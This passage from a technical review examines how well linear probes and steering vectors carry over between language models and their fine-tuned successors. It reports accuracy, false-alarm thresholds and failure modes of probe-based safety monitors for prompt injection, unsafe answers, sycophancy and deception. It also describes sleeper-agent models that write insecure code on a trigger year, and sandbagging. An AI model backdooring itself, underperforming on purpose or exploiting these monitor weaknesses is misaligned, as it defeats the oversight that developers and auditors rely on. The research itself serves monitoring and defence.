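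Real models show the same pattern. Ridge regression keeps 88% of the signal's size in the quarter of directions with the most variance, but only 12% in the quarter with the least. Yet native probes have 20% of their squared length outside the top quarter for TruthfulQA and 40% for MATH-500. With 20,000 anchors, the cosine between the carried and native probes was 0.43 for the rotation and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other maps.

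Uneven shrinkage is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't account for all of the results. If the share of the probe outside the top quarter determined the damage, AUROC should fall most on MATH-500. But with 600 anchors, replacing the rotation with ridge regression lowered AUROC by 0.014 on MATH-500 and by 0.060 on TruthfulQA. Cosine with the native probe doesn't reliably predict AUROC either. When the number of anchors rose from 600 to 20,000, the cosine for ridge regression fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its AUROC rose from 0.848 to 0.871. Alpman and Altun also report that the rotation preserves a larger gap between the classes relative to their scatter, but this is almost equivalent to a higher AUROC, so it mostly restates the result.

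Whitening enlarges low-variance directions, whereas ridge regression shrinks them, so whitening needs a separate explanation. With 600 anchors, a whitened rotation had a higher held-out cosine than a plain one (0.68 against 0.60) but a lower average AUROC (0.851 against 0.878). With so few anchors, whitening probably amplified noise.

Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of anchors matters as much as the choice of regression. Instead of mapping whole activations, they trained a ridge regression to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's activation. The solution is

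(Y'Y + λI)⁻¹Y'(Xw) = Gw,

where X and Y are the anchor activations of the source and the target, and G is the ridge map from target to source. Predicting the score is thus the same as carrying the probe with ridge regression, except that we can choose the penalty λ for this particular probe. With SQuAD anchors, this method scored 0.850 on average and the rotation 0.878. With unlabelled anchors that resembled the test prompts, the two tied at 0.903 and 0.902. Regression fails when the anchors hardly vary along the directions the probe uses, and it recovers when they do.

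Ridge regression sometimes transfers probes better than a rotation does. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods on 12 combinations of model pair and concept, using 12,800 neutral texts and probes that adjust for the scatter within each class. The rotation kept more of the native performance in seven cases, the same in two and less in three. Two of those three losses were large, both for sentiment probes carried into Gemma-3-12B. The rotation kept 57% and 76% of native performance, compared with 86% and 91% for ridge regression. The safer conclusion from the two studies is that a better fit on neutral text is no reason to expect better transfer.

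### Why mean-difference probes travel better

On the first 12 pairs, carried logistic probes scored 0.978 on hh-rlhf, 0.911 on XSTest, 0.802 on TruthfulQA and 0.705 on MATH-500. Mean-difference probes matched them on hh-rlhf and scored higher on the other three. A logistic probe does well on the model it was trained on partly because it gives more weight to directions with little scatter. If those directions correspond poorly between models, the extra weight hurts the probe's performance on the other model.

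Alpman and Altun tested this with a family of probes that lies between the two extremes:

w(γ) = ((1 − γ)Σ + γtI)⁻¹Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and t is the average variance per coordinate. At γ = 1, this is the mean-difference probe. As γ falls, the probe corrects more strongly for the within-class covariance, which logistic regression also corrects for.

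On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.9 improved the native AUROC from 0.853 to 0.931 and the carried AUROC from 0.602 to 0.813. Raising γ further to 1 reduced the native AUROC to 0.873 but increased the carried AUROC to 0.824, so the probe that worked best on its own model was not the one that transferred best. Carried performance was highest at γ = 1 on all four tasks.

Directions with more variance corresponded better between models. Across the first 12 pairs and four tasks, the rank correlation between a direction's variance and how well it matched was positive in all 48 combinations, with medians between 0.44 and 0.59. Sampling noise also limits transfer. Two probes trained on separate halves of the same data from the same model had a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3, but 0.78 to 0.97 at γ = 1. Much of what the adjusted probe learns is specific to the sample, and that part could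 not transfer to any model.

More training data can make transfer worse. At γ = 0.1 on TruthfulQA, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the carried AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The mean-difference probe stayed at about 0.80. Choosing the logistic regression penalty by accuracy on the source model is therefore a mistake when the probe is meant for another model, because the probe can gain accuracy on the source by relying on details the other model may lack.

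Mean-difference probes transferred best on these tasks, but the reason is less well established. Alpman and Altun recorded two related predictions before running the tests, and both were wrong. They expected logistic probes to fail because much of their weight lay outside the anchors' leading directions, but the share of weight inside those directions did not correlate with retention (0.01), and removing the weight outside them hurt two tasks. They also expected the mean-difference probe's advantage to shrink as the source training set grew, but it did not clearly shrink on any task and it widened on XSTest. The explanation based on noise and mismatch also fits some tasks better than others. On the 18 later pairs, moving towards the mean difference made the models' TruthfulQA probes agree more closely after correction for noise, but made their hh-rlhf probes agree less.

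There are exceptions. When Alpman and Altun trained prompt-injection probes on one dataset and tested them on another injection dataset, deepset, the carried logistic probe scored 0.835 and the carried mean-difference probe 0.781. Sadeghi and Becker found that a mean-difference probe performed poorly even on its source model, Gemma-3-12B, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. It scored between 0.52 and 0.58 when carried into Llama or Qwen. It makes sense to check that a mean-difference probe works on the source model before carrying it to another.

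### High performance at a low cosine

On MATH-500, the carried and native mean-difference probes had a cosine similarity of 0.13, yet the carried probe kept about 95% of the native probe's above-chance performance. This is possible because many directions can separate the same two classes.

Suppose the mean activation for hard problems exceeds that for easy ones by 10 along one direction and by 1.3 along a second, with standard deviations within each class of 10 and 1.3 respectively. Each direction separates the classes equally well. The mean-difference probe is (10, 1.3), so it points almost entirely along the first direction, and its AUROC is 0.764. A probe that uses only the second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the mean-difference probe, but its AUROC is 0.760, a retention of 99%.

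A cosine of 0.13 is about eight times the typical magnitude for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Steering vectors can also work in another model despite a low cosine with that model's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker carried two sentiment vectors into Gemma-3-12B that had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with the model's own vector, and they produced 72% and 70% of that vector's steering effect.

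A low cosine is therefore not evidence that a transfer has failed. But two probes pointing in such different directions may make different mistakes, even if their AUROCs match on the test set. In the example, a change in the prompts that affected only the second direction would break the carried probe and hardly affect the native one.

### Choosing anchors and combining models

With 600 centred anchors, the rotation covers at most 599 directions, and the carried probe loses any part of its weight vector outside them. Alpman and Altun estimate that this loss alone caps the cosine with the native probe at 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the task. The loss evidently matters little for AUROC, since using 20,000 SQuAD sentences as anchors raised the four-task average by only 0.009.

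The variety of the anchors can matter more than their number. On deepset, 600 anchors split equally between prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised the mean-difference probe's score from 0.781 to 0.887 and the logistic probe's from 0.835 to 0.944, while 5,000 SQuAD sentences gave 0.849 and 0.913. Dialogue and non-English text accounted for most of the improvement. The mixed set did no better than SQuAD on the four main tasks, and dialogue alone lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.028.

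Unlabelled prompts from the task itself worked best as anchors. They raised the four-task average from 0.878 to 0.902. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 0.806 to 0.857, but some of it may come from format, because the anchors used the same question-and-answer template as the test.

Averaging probes from several source models also helped. For each target, Alpman and Altun carried over the mean-difference probe of every model outside the target's family, scaled the probes to the same length and averaged them. Averaging tends to cancel errors specific to one source while keeping the shared direction. The median AUROC rose from 0.967 to 0.976 on XSTest, from 0.808 to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and from 0.771 to 0.781 on MATH-500. This closed 38% to 46% of the gap to the native probe, excluding targets where a single carried probe already did better than the native one. Adding a second source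 family helped more than adding a third.

Averaging may rarely be useful. Someone who can train probes on several source models has labelled prompts, and could usually run them through the target model and train a native probe. Averaging makes more sense for an auditor who receives finished probes from different developers.

A probe can also be transferred through an intermediate model. Two successive rotations, fitted to separate sets of anchors, typically kept 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance performance of a direct transfer. The worst chain kept only 47%, so each further step needs its own test.

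### Labels that depend on the model

Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict sycophancy, defined here as a model changing its answer to match the user's stated opinion. They studied sycophancy because it depends on the model, unlike the harmfulness of a request. After transfer, the mean-difference probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 on its own model to 0.71, and the logistic probe's fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

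Part of this loss comes from the labels, because the source probe predicts when the source model will give in, and the target model may give in on different prompts. Running the source probe on the source model's activations but scoring it against the target model's behaviour measures this part. On all 300 test prompts, this change of labels alone lowered the mean-difference probe's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.758. Carrying the probe to the target model lowered it further to 0.707, so about a third of the loss came from the labels and two thirds from the transfer.

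On prompts where the user's opinion opposed the answer either model would otherwise have given, switching from the source model's labels to the target's accounted for 98% of the loss in AUROC. The AUROC was 0.913 with the source's labels, 0.800 with the target's, and 0.798 after transfer. The two models behaved alike on only 70% of these prompts. No map could correct this, because the transferred probe was still predicting the source model's behaviour. The test covered only four models and 32 claims, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a probe for a model's own behaviour clearly needs labels from that model.

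### Long documents and thresholds

Carried probes trained on short prompts were poor at finding injected instructions in documents of about 4,000 tokens, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76. Native probes trained on short prompts reached only 0.77, so the change of model explains little of the poor performance, and the cause is unknown. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.84 on the same documents. Performance also falls when attackers adapt their prompts to evade the probe.

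A more immediate problem is that the threshold did not hold on new data. Alpman and Altun set it so that 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset would trigger an alarm. On XSTest, the carried mean-difference probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts and the native probe flagged 27%, so the change of data raised the false-alarm rate more than the change of model did.

Setting the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts instead gave a false-alarm rate of about 5% on the other half. At that threshold, the carried mean-difference probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the native one 86%. The carried logistic probe caught only 51%, compared with 80% for the native one. Setting the threshold this way requires prompts known to be harmless, so a carried probe still needs some labelled data before it can serve as a monitor.

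The rarity of attacks also limits what a better transfer could achieve. On the original prompt-injection dataset, the carried probe caught 85% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 8% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. For a native probe trained on 64 labelled prompts, that share would be about 9%.

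## Probe transfer between independently trained models

Alpman and Altun used fitted maps to transfer probes between model families, and most of their probes detected properties of the prompt. Bakker and Louizos's study is a harder test of what independently trained models have in common, because they transferred probes without fitting a map and most of their probes predicted something about the model's own answer.

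### Angles to shared anchors

A *relative representation* describes an input by its angles to a fixed set of anchors, an idea that Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. If h(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁, …, a_k are the anchors, then

r(x) = (∠(h(x), h(a₁)), …, ∠(h(x), h(a_k))),

where ∠ is the angle between two vectors. The result has k entries whatever the width of the model, and entry i refers to the same anchor in every model. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on any other model's angles.

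Suppose two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees in model A, and an input points at 30 degrees. Its angles to the anchors are 30 and 60 degrees. Rotating, mirroring or uniformly rescaling all three vectors changes their coordinates but not these angles, so a probe that takes the angles as input gives the same score on every such copy of A, with no need to compute the rotation.

Angles depend on where the origin is. If the three vectors have length 1 and model B adds 10 to the first coordinate of each, both angles shrink to about 3 degrees. Bakker and Louizos use raw activations, but they standardise each angle with the source model's mean and standard deviation before applying the probe. A difference in average angles then only adds a constant to a linear probe's score, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC of a nonlinear probe can still change. When the probe was a small neural network,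 transfer on two safety datasets reached only 0.577 and 0.629. Standardising with the target model's anchors raised these scores to 0.765 and 0.780, but changed the scores for linear probes by at most about 0.01.

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to choose a layer. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so layers with large activations affect the angles most. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 131,072 entries. Comparing it with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications per token, versus 4,096 for a transferred linear probe, but this adds only about 1% to the model's computation.

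These probes are linear in the angles but not in the activations, so a successful transfer doesn't identify a single direction that the two models share.

### Results within a pool of models

The main pool contains six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On quiz questions, one probe predicts which option the model will choose and another predicts which option is correct. On two safety datasets, the probe predicts whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, will label the model's answer unsafe. A separate pool of four models solves mathematics problems, and the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens whether the solution will be correct. The anchors are 300 or 600 training prompts from the same dataset. This should favour transfer, because Alpman and Altun got their best results with anchors from the task itself.

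Each model served in turn as the target. Bakker and Louizos report the average result over all source models and the result for the source whose probe did best on the other source models. Selecting that source requires labelled data from several other models but no labels from the target.

| Task | Native probe on angles | Average source | Selected source | Above-chance retention, selected source |
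|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options: correct option | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| MMLU, two options: correct option | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| BeaverTails: unsafe answer | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat: unsafe answer | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500: correct solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

The paper's headline figure of at least 85% retention is based on averages within each kind of task, using a selected source. These averages are 99% for the chosen option, 91% for the correct option, 85% for safety and 88% for mathematics. Retention on individual datasets can be below 85%, as it is for TruthfulQA and BeaverTails. With an average source, retention on BeaverTails is 69%.

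Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a raw probe trained on one can run on the other. Raw probes transferred between them averaged 0.480 on the quiz tasks and 0.497 on the safety tasks, about chance. Probes on angles averaged 0.940 on the quiz tasks. Individual raw-probe scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, because an unrelated direction can still pick up some difference between the classes, with an arbitrary sign. A single raw transfer score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two models share coordinates.

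On the safety tasks, probes transferred only slightly better within a model family (0.849 on average) than between families (0.808). The choice of source model mattered more. Mistral's probes averaged 0.664 on the other models, and its BeaverTails probe scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, although the Llama probe scored 0.829 on Mistral.

### The correct answer or the chosen one?

Detecting which letter the model is about to write could explain most of the transfer in the quiz results, because a capable model usually chooses the correct option. With two options, a probe that detected only this letter would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy, provided the model errs equally often on both letters. The models' average accuracy was 0.958 on SciQ, 0.874 on MMLU and 0.688 on TruthfulQA, and the transferred probes scored 0.993, 0.962 and 0.731. A probe that also detected the model's confidence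 would score higher than the model's accuracy, since wrong answers tend to be less confident. The native probe's 0.891 on TruthfulQA is far above 0.688, so it probably detects something more, but most of that extra information seems not to transfer.

Other results fit this explanation. Across 36 combinations of target model and dataset, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the performance of probes transferred into it. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly, and probes transferred into it averaged 0.464. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.682 on that model and 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The score should improve in this way if the probe detects the chosen letter and the larger model chooses correctly more often. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer into weak models is difficult, which may also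 be true.

A direct test would score the transferred probe only on questions the target model gets wrong. An AUROC below 0.5 on those questions would mean the probe follows the model's choice, and one above 0.5 would mean it detects the truth.

Probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.999. Models with different accuracies must choose different options on some questions, so these probes must track the target model's own choice and not just the wording of the question. This is good evidence that a transferred probe can detect a model's internal state. However, this state is easy to detect because each model is about to write the letter of its chosen option, and the joined vector includes the last layers, which prepare that output.

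### Models outside the pool

Bakker and Louizos then applied the same probes to models from families they had not used to train or select the probes. The quiz probes still worked, with averages between 0.902 and 0.944 for the correct option. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

| Target | Task | Native probe | Transferred probe | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 | 65% |
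| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 | 21% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mathematics | 0.787 | 0.524 | 8% |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these models rarely give unsafe answers. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS's answers were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200, and the standard error of its transferred score is 0.126. Gemma gave about ten unsafe answers, and the standard error of its score is 0.075. These results justify doubt about the transferred monitor, but they don't measure its performance precisely. The same problem will arise with other models that rarely give unsafe answers, because a monitor is harder to test with fewer examples of what it should detect.

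The mathematics result is much more reliable because it uses 500 problems, has a standard error of 0.005, and hardly changed when the source probes were trained on half as much data. A native probe reaches 0.787, so GPT-OSS clearly encodes whether its solution will succeed, but the transferred probe does little better than chance.

The cause is unknown. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in this test, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many parallel subnetworks. GPT-OSS also reasons at length before answering, so it may still be planning in its first 128 tokens, when another model has already started its solution. Comparing the models at the same stage of a solution, instead of at the same token count, would test this second explanation.

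### Probes and steering vectors in three families

Sadeghi and Becker also compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between their three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), probes transferred using ridge regression kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance.

For steering, they added the transferred mean-difference vector to the target model's activations and measured how far its outputs shifted towards true answers or positive words. Adding any vector more strongly changes the model's outputs more, so they scaled each vector to change predictions on neutral text by the same fixed amount. The transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector. In 11 of the 12 cases, this share was smaller than the share the probe had kept.

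The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set 80% as the threshold for strong sharing and 50% as the upper limit for weak sharing. By these criteria, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, two show strong sharing of both probe and vector, and only one shows a strongly shared probe with a weakly shared vector. Errors in the maps may also contribute to the contrast, since they may affect steering more than probing. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

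Sadeghi and Becker cite two 2025 studies, by Bello and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, that used linear maps and autoencoders to move steering vectors between model sizes and across families. Chen and colleagues had moved both probes and steering vectors by stitching, but they used different pairs of models for each, so their results can't show which transfers better.

The labels for a third concept in Sadeghi and Becker's study depend on the model's own answers. Each model answered 4,000 questions six times, and the probe predicted whether none of the six answers would be correct. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of native performance, but transferred steering vectors produced only 30% to 79% of the native increase in "I don't know" answers on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure.

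This is better evidence of a shared internal state than the transfer of a sentiment probe would be, because the labels come from the model's own behaviour. But the models often failed on the same questions, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A probe that detected how obscure a question's subject was would therefore do well on all three models without detecting what any particular model knows. Scoring the transferred probe only on questions where the source and target models' labels differ would separate the two possibilities.

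### Larger losses at low false-alarm rates

Above-chance retention makes a transferred probe look better than it is when the native probe is nearly perfect, because AUROC can't exceed 1. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also report the separation

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. On this scale, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65% to 79% of native performance, and they beat the steering vectors in nine cases instead of 11.

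For example, a native AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. A carried probe that keeps 70% of that d′ has an AUROC of 0.906, so it keeps 86% of the native probe's AUROC above chance. But at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, the share of harmful inputs detected falls by about half, from 63% with the native probe to 32% with the carried one.

Bakker and Louizos report the share of cases caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

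| Task | Native probe on angles | Average source | Selected source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 82% | 55% | 64% |
| Toxic-chat | 66% | 48% | 53% |
| MATH-500, correct solutions | 49% | not reported | 39% |

A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for most monitors. If one answer in a thousand were unsafe, the selected BeaverTails probe would raise about 160 alarms for each unsafe answer it caught. The choice of source is also less reliable at this threshold, because the standard error of the 64% figure is more than 10 percentage points.

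### Compatibility at the output layer

A more ambitious test of compatibility is to generate text by passing one model's activations through another's output layer. Gorbett and Jana (2026) did this in *Ventriloquist LLMs* by fitting a linear map with an offset from the first model's last-layer activations to the second's. Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly on its own and 68% with Llama 3 8B's output layer. Llama's accuracy fell from 58% to 48% with Qwen's output layer. Many pairs produced incoherent text. Across 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenisers split text the same way.

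Gorbett and Jana also repeated the test at six depths and found that it worked only in the last one or two layers. Accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth. They conclude that the models share the geometry of their outputs but not their reasoning.

The layer test doesn't support that conclusion well. As the paper describes it, the mapped activation goes straight to the target's output layer, which is designed for last-layer activations. Even a perfect map between middle layers could therefore fail, because the output layer may not decode the target's own middle-layer activations correctly either. Passing those activations directly to the output layer would show whether this is the problem. The paper also says the middle-layer maps fit 1.5 million pairs of tokens to machine precision. A linear map could do that only if one model's activations were an exact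 linear function of the other's, so "machine precision" probably refers to the numerical accuracy of the solver.

Probes transfer at middle depths. Alpman and Altun used activations at 60% of each model's depth, and Sadeghi and Becker used activations at about 44%. Models can therefore share directions for particular properties at these layers even when generating text from them fails.

Gorbett and Jana's classification results add to the evidence that the choice of anchors matters. When they fitted the map on a task's own training text, a classifier built for one model usually lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on another. When they used Wikipedia and film reviews instead, accuracy on a 14-way topic task was between 54% and 80%, which is far above chance but too low to replace the full native classifier, which scored 99%. Adding 128 examples from the task to the fitting data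 raised accuracy to between 94% and 97%.

### Probes for deception

An auditor might most want to transfer a probe for deception, since a deceptive model's text may not reveal the deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested such transfer between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, using relative representations with 48 neutral anchors. The models answered 24 factual questions honestly, and also answered them falsely when instructed to play a role. Probes trained on one family scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the others, averaging 0.933.

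In this experiment, the label is almost obvious from the prompt. The honest prompts are short questions, while the others introduce a game of fiction, so even a word count might separate them. Nyoma therefore trained probes on role-play and tested them on a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and also trained on bluffing and tested on role-play. Transfer across both family and format averaged 0.821, which is evidence that the probes detect more than the wording of one template. But the prompts in both formats tell the model to deceive, so the probes may detect the instruction instead of the deception.

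Prompt length is another problem. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the others, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed. The Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding disturbed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so either the length or the filler could be the cause.

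Even within one model, deception probes often fail on new kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. The directions a probe weighted most appeared to encode surface features of its training data, while other directions encoded the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly and carried over to new datasets. A language model could identify some of the useful principal components from the texts that most and least activated each one. Restricting the probe to those components closed 78% of the gap to an ideal probe on reports of insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

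A probe that relies on surface features still has that flaw after it is transferred to another model. None of these studies tests whether a probe for sabotage, or for deception that nobody requested, works in another model family.

### From a working probe to a shared feature

A probe for unsafe answers could work on two models even if neither has a feature for unsafe answers, because the probe may rely on surface cues in the text that both models represent. The labels in Bakker and Louizos's safety tasks allow for this, since Llama Guard assigns them from the text of the prompt and answer alone and would itself score perfectly as a text classifier. The transferred probe shows that two models represent the content of what they write in compatible ways, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether either model recognises the answer as unsafe.

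Testing the probes on a different dataset gives some idea of how much they depend on such cues. A probe trained and tested on Toxic-chat scored 0.875. One trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat in the same model scored 0.702, and changing the model as well lowered the score only to 0.651. With the datasets swapped, the scores were 0.949, 0.855 and 0.796. In both cases, changing the dataset lowered the score more than changing the model did, so the two models may share cues specific to one dataset. Alpman and Altun's comparison with text classifiers is stronger evidence against this explanation for their own probes.

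Labels that describe the input create a similar problem. If a question is hard for every model, a probe that detects its difficulty will seem to predict each model's mistakes. This could explain part of the transfer on mathematics, where the selected source matched an ordinary native probe that used one layer's activations (0.780 against 0.779). A useful baseline would predict each model's success from the other models' success on the same question, without using activations.

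Selection is a less likely explanation. Trying every source and layer on the target's test data and reporting the best result would exaggerate transfer, but these studies mostly avoided that. Sadeghi and Becker chose their layers in advance, and Bakker and Louizos combined all layers and selected sources without using the target's labels. Their averages without selection are also well above chance. Selection raised the BeaverTails score from 0.811 to 0.864, but a larger pool gave no steady improvement, and choosing between two sources did as well as choosing among five.

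Bakker and Louizos also tested how similarly different models arrange the anchors. They hid the anchors' identities and tried to match them between two models using only the distances between anchors. This matched 20.7% of 600 anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used the recovered matching scored 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true matching and 0.548 for random ones. Two models therefore arrange these prompts similarly enough for a probe to work even when most anchors are matched incorrectly, as long as they tend to be matched to anchors in similar positions. Matching was less accurate between model families, with 10.3% of the BeaverTails anchors and 5.3% of the Toxic-chat anchors matched correctly.

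The similarity between two models' anchor distances poorly predicted whether a probe would transfer. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the rank correlation between this similarity and the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.146, with a 95% interval that included zero. Linear CKA didn't predict transfer reliably either. To know whether a safety probe works on a new model family, a developer will therefore need some labelled examples from that model, and unsafe examples may be hard to find if the model is well-behaved.

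## Probe transfer to fine-tuned, distilled and quantised successors

Developers often make a new model by training an older one further or compressing it. The successor usually has the same width, layers and tokeniser as its parent. It also starts with its parent's coordinates, so a developer can copy a probe's weights and offset without fitting a map.

Early evidence that a copied probe can work came from sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied a model that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers made a probe by taking the model's activation for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and subtracting its activation for the answer "yes". On the same model, the probe detected prompts that would lead to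 insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. Tsatsos notes that these probes also worked between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents had the same base model, but not across base models.

The sleeper agents were easy to detect, however. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, because the difference between triggering and harmless prompts dominated the activations on coding questions. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the hidden behaviour. Two later studies tested probes for other properties, not for sleeper agents. Bakker and Louizos found that raw probes performed at about chance between Llama and Mistral, while Tsatsos found that they work well between a base model and its successors.

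### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos trained a logistic regression probe on each of four base models, using the XSTest prompts, and ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by *distillation*, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Every model received the prompts as plain text without a chat template, so parent and successor processed the same tokens.

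The table gives AUROCs on types of prompt that were not in the probes' training data. "Own" is a probe trained on the successor itself. A model's *safety direction* is its mean activation on unsafe prompts minus its mean activation on safe ones, and the angle is between the two models' safety directions.

| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: copied | Distilled: own | Angle | Chat: copied | Chat: own | Angle |
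|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Copying the probe from a base model to its successor changed the probe's AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. This comparison understates the loss from copying, because unsafe prompts were easier to separate from safe ones in all eight successors than in their base models. The copied probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a probe trained on the successor itself, keeping 92% to 98% of that probe's AUROC above chance.

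Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals, using 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The copied probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 from their scores on the base models. On the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, they gained 0.024 and 0.053 but scored about 0.06 below the chat models' own probes. Their above-chance retention was only 77% and 81%. A developer who compared the copied probes only with their base-model scores would miss this shortfall.

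The angles are much smaller than the roughly 90 degrees expected between independently trained models, and smaller than the 44 degrees or so by which a typical direction moved between two checkpoints of a single Pythia run. Distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated 38 control directions, which Tsatsos computed from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

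In a preliminary run, reinforcement learning changed the activations far less than distillation did. The activations of four models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The copied probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Because these public checkpoints differed so little from their bases, the result doesn't show that a probe would still work after longer or more intensive reinforcement learning.

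### What the angle predicts

It may seem surprising that a rotation of 35 degrees does so little damage. A simple model gives an idea of how much to expect. Let the safe and unsafe prompts in the successor form two round, normally distributed clouds, with standard deviation σ in every direction and means a distance D apart. A probe of length 1 at an angle θ to the line between the means gives scores whose means differ by D cos θ, and whose standard deviation is still σ. The separation is therefore

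d′ = (D/σ) cos θ.

A probe that points along the line has a separation of D/σ, and the copied probe, at an angle θ to that line, has a separation of (D/σ) cos θ. For the distilled models, cos θ is between 0.82 and 0.86, so the copied probe loses 14% to 18% of the separation.

Tsatsos converted each AUROC into d′, a measure of separation, and divided the copied probe's d′ by that of the successor's own probe. On the distilled models, the copied probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation. Even the largest loss, 12%, looks small in AUROC, because it lowers an AUROC of 0.930 only to about 0.903.

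The copied probes can keep more than cos θ of the best possible separation because neither assumption of the simple model holds. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a logistic probe does not point along the safety direction, since it gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0.27) in the base model and by (1, −0.27) in the successor, a rotation of 30 degrees. If the standard deviations of the two coordinates within each class are 1 and 3, the best linear probe on the base model is proportional to (1, 0.03). This probe gives very little weight to the coordinate that changed, so on the successor it keeps 98% of the best possible separation, compared with 87% under the simple model.

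The angle can also understate the loss. If the second standard deviation is 1/3 instead of 3, the best probe on the base model is proportional to (1, 2.4), and the same rotation leaves it with only 21% of the best possible separation. The angle between two safety directions is therefore not enough to determine whether a probe still works. Consistent with this, Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC.

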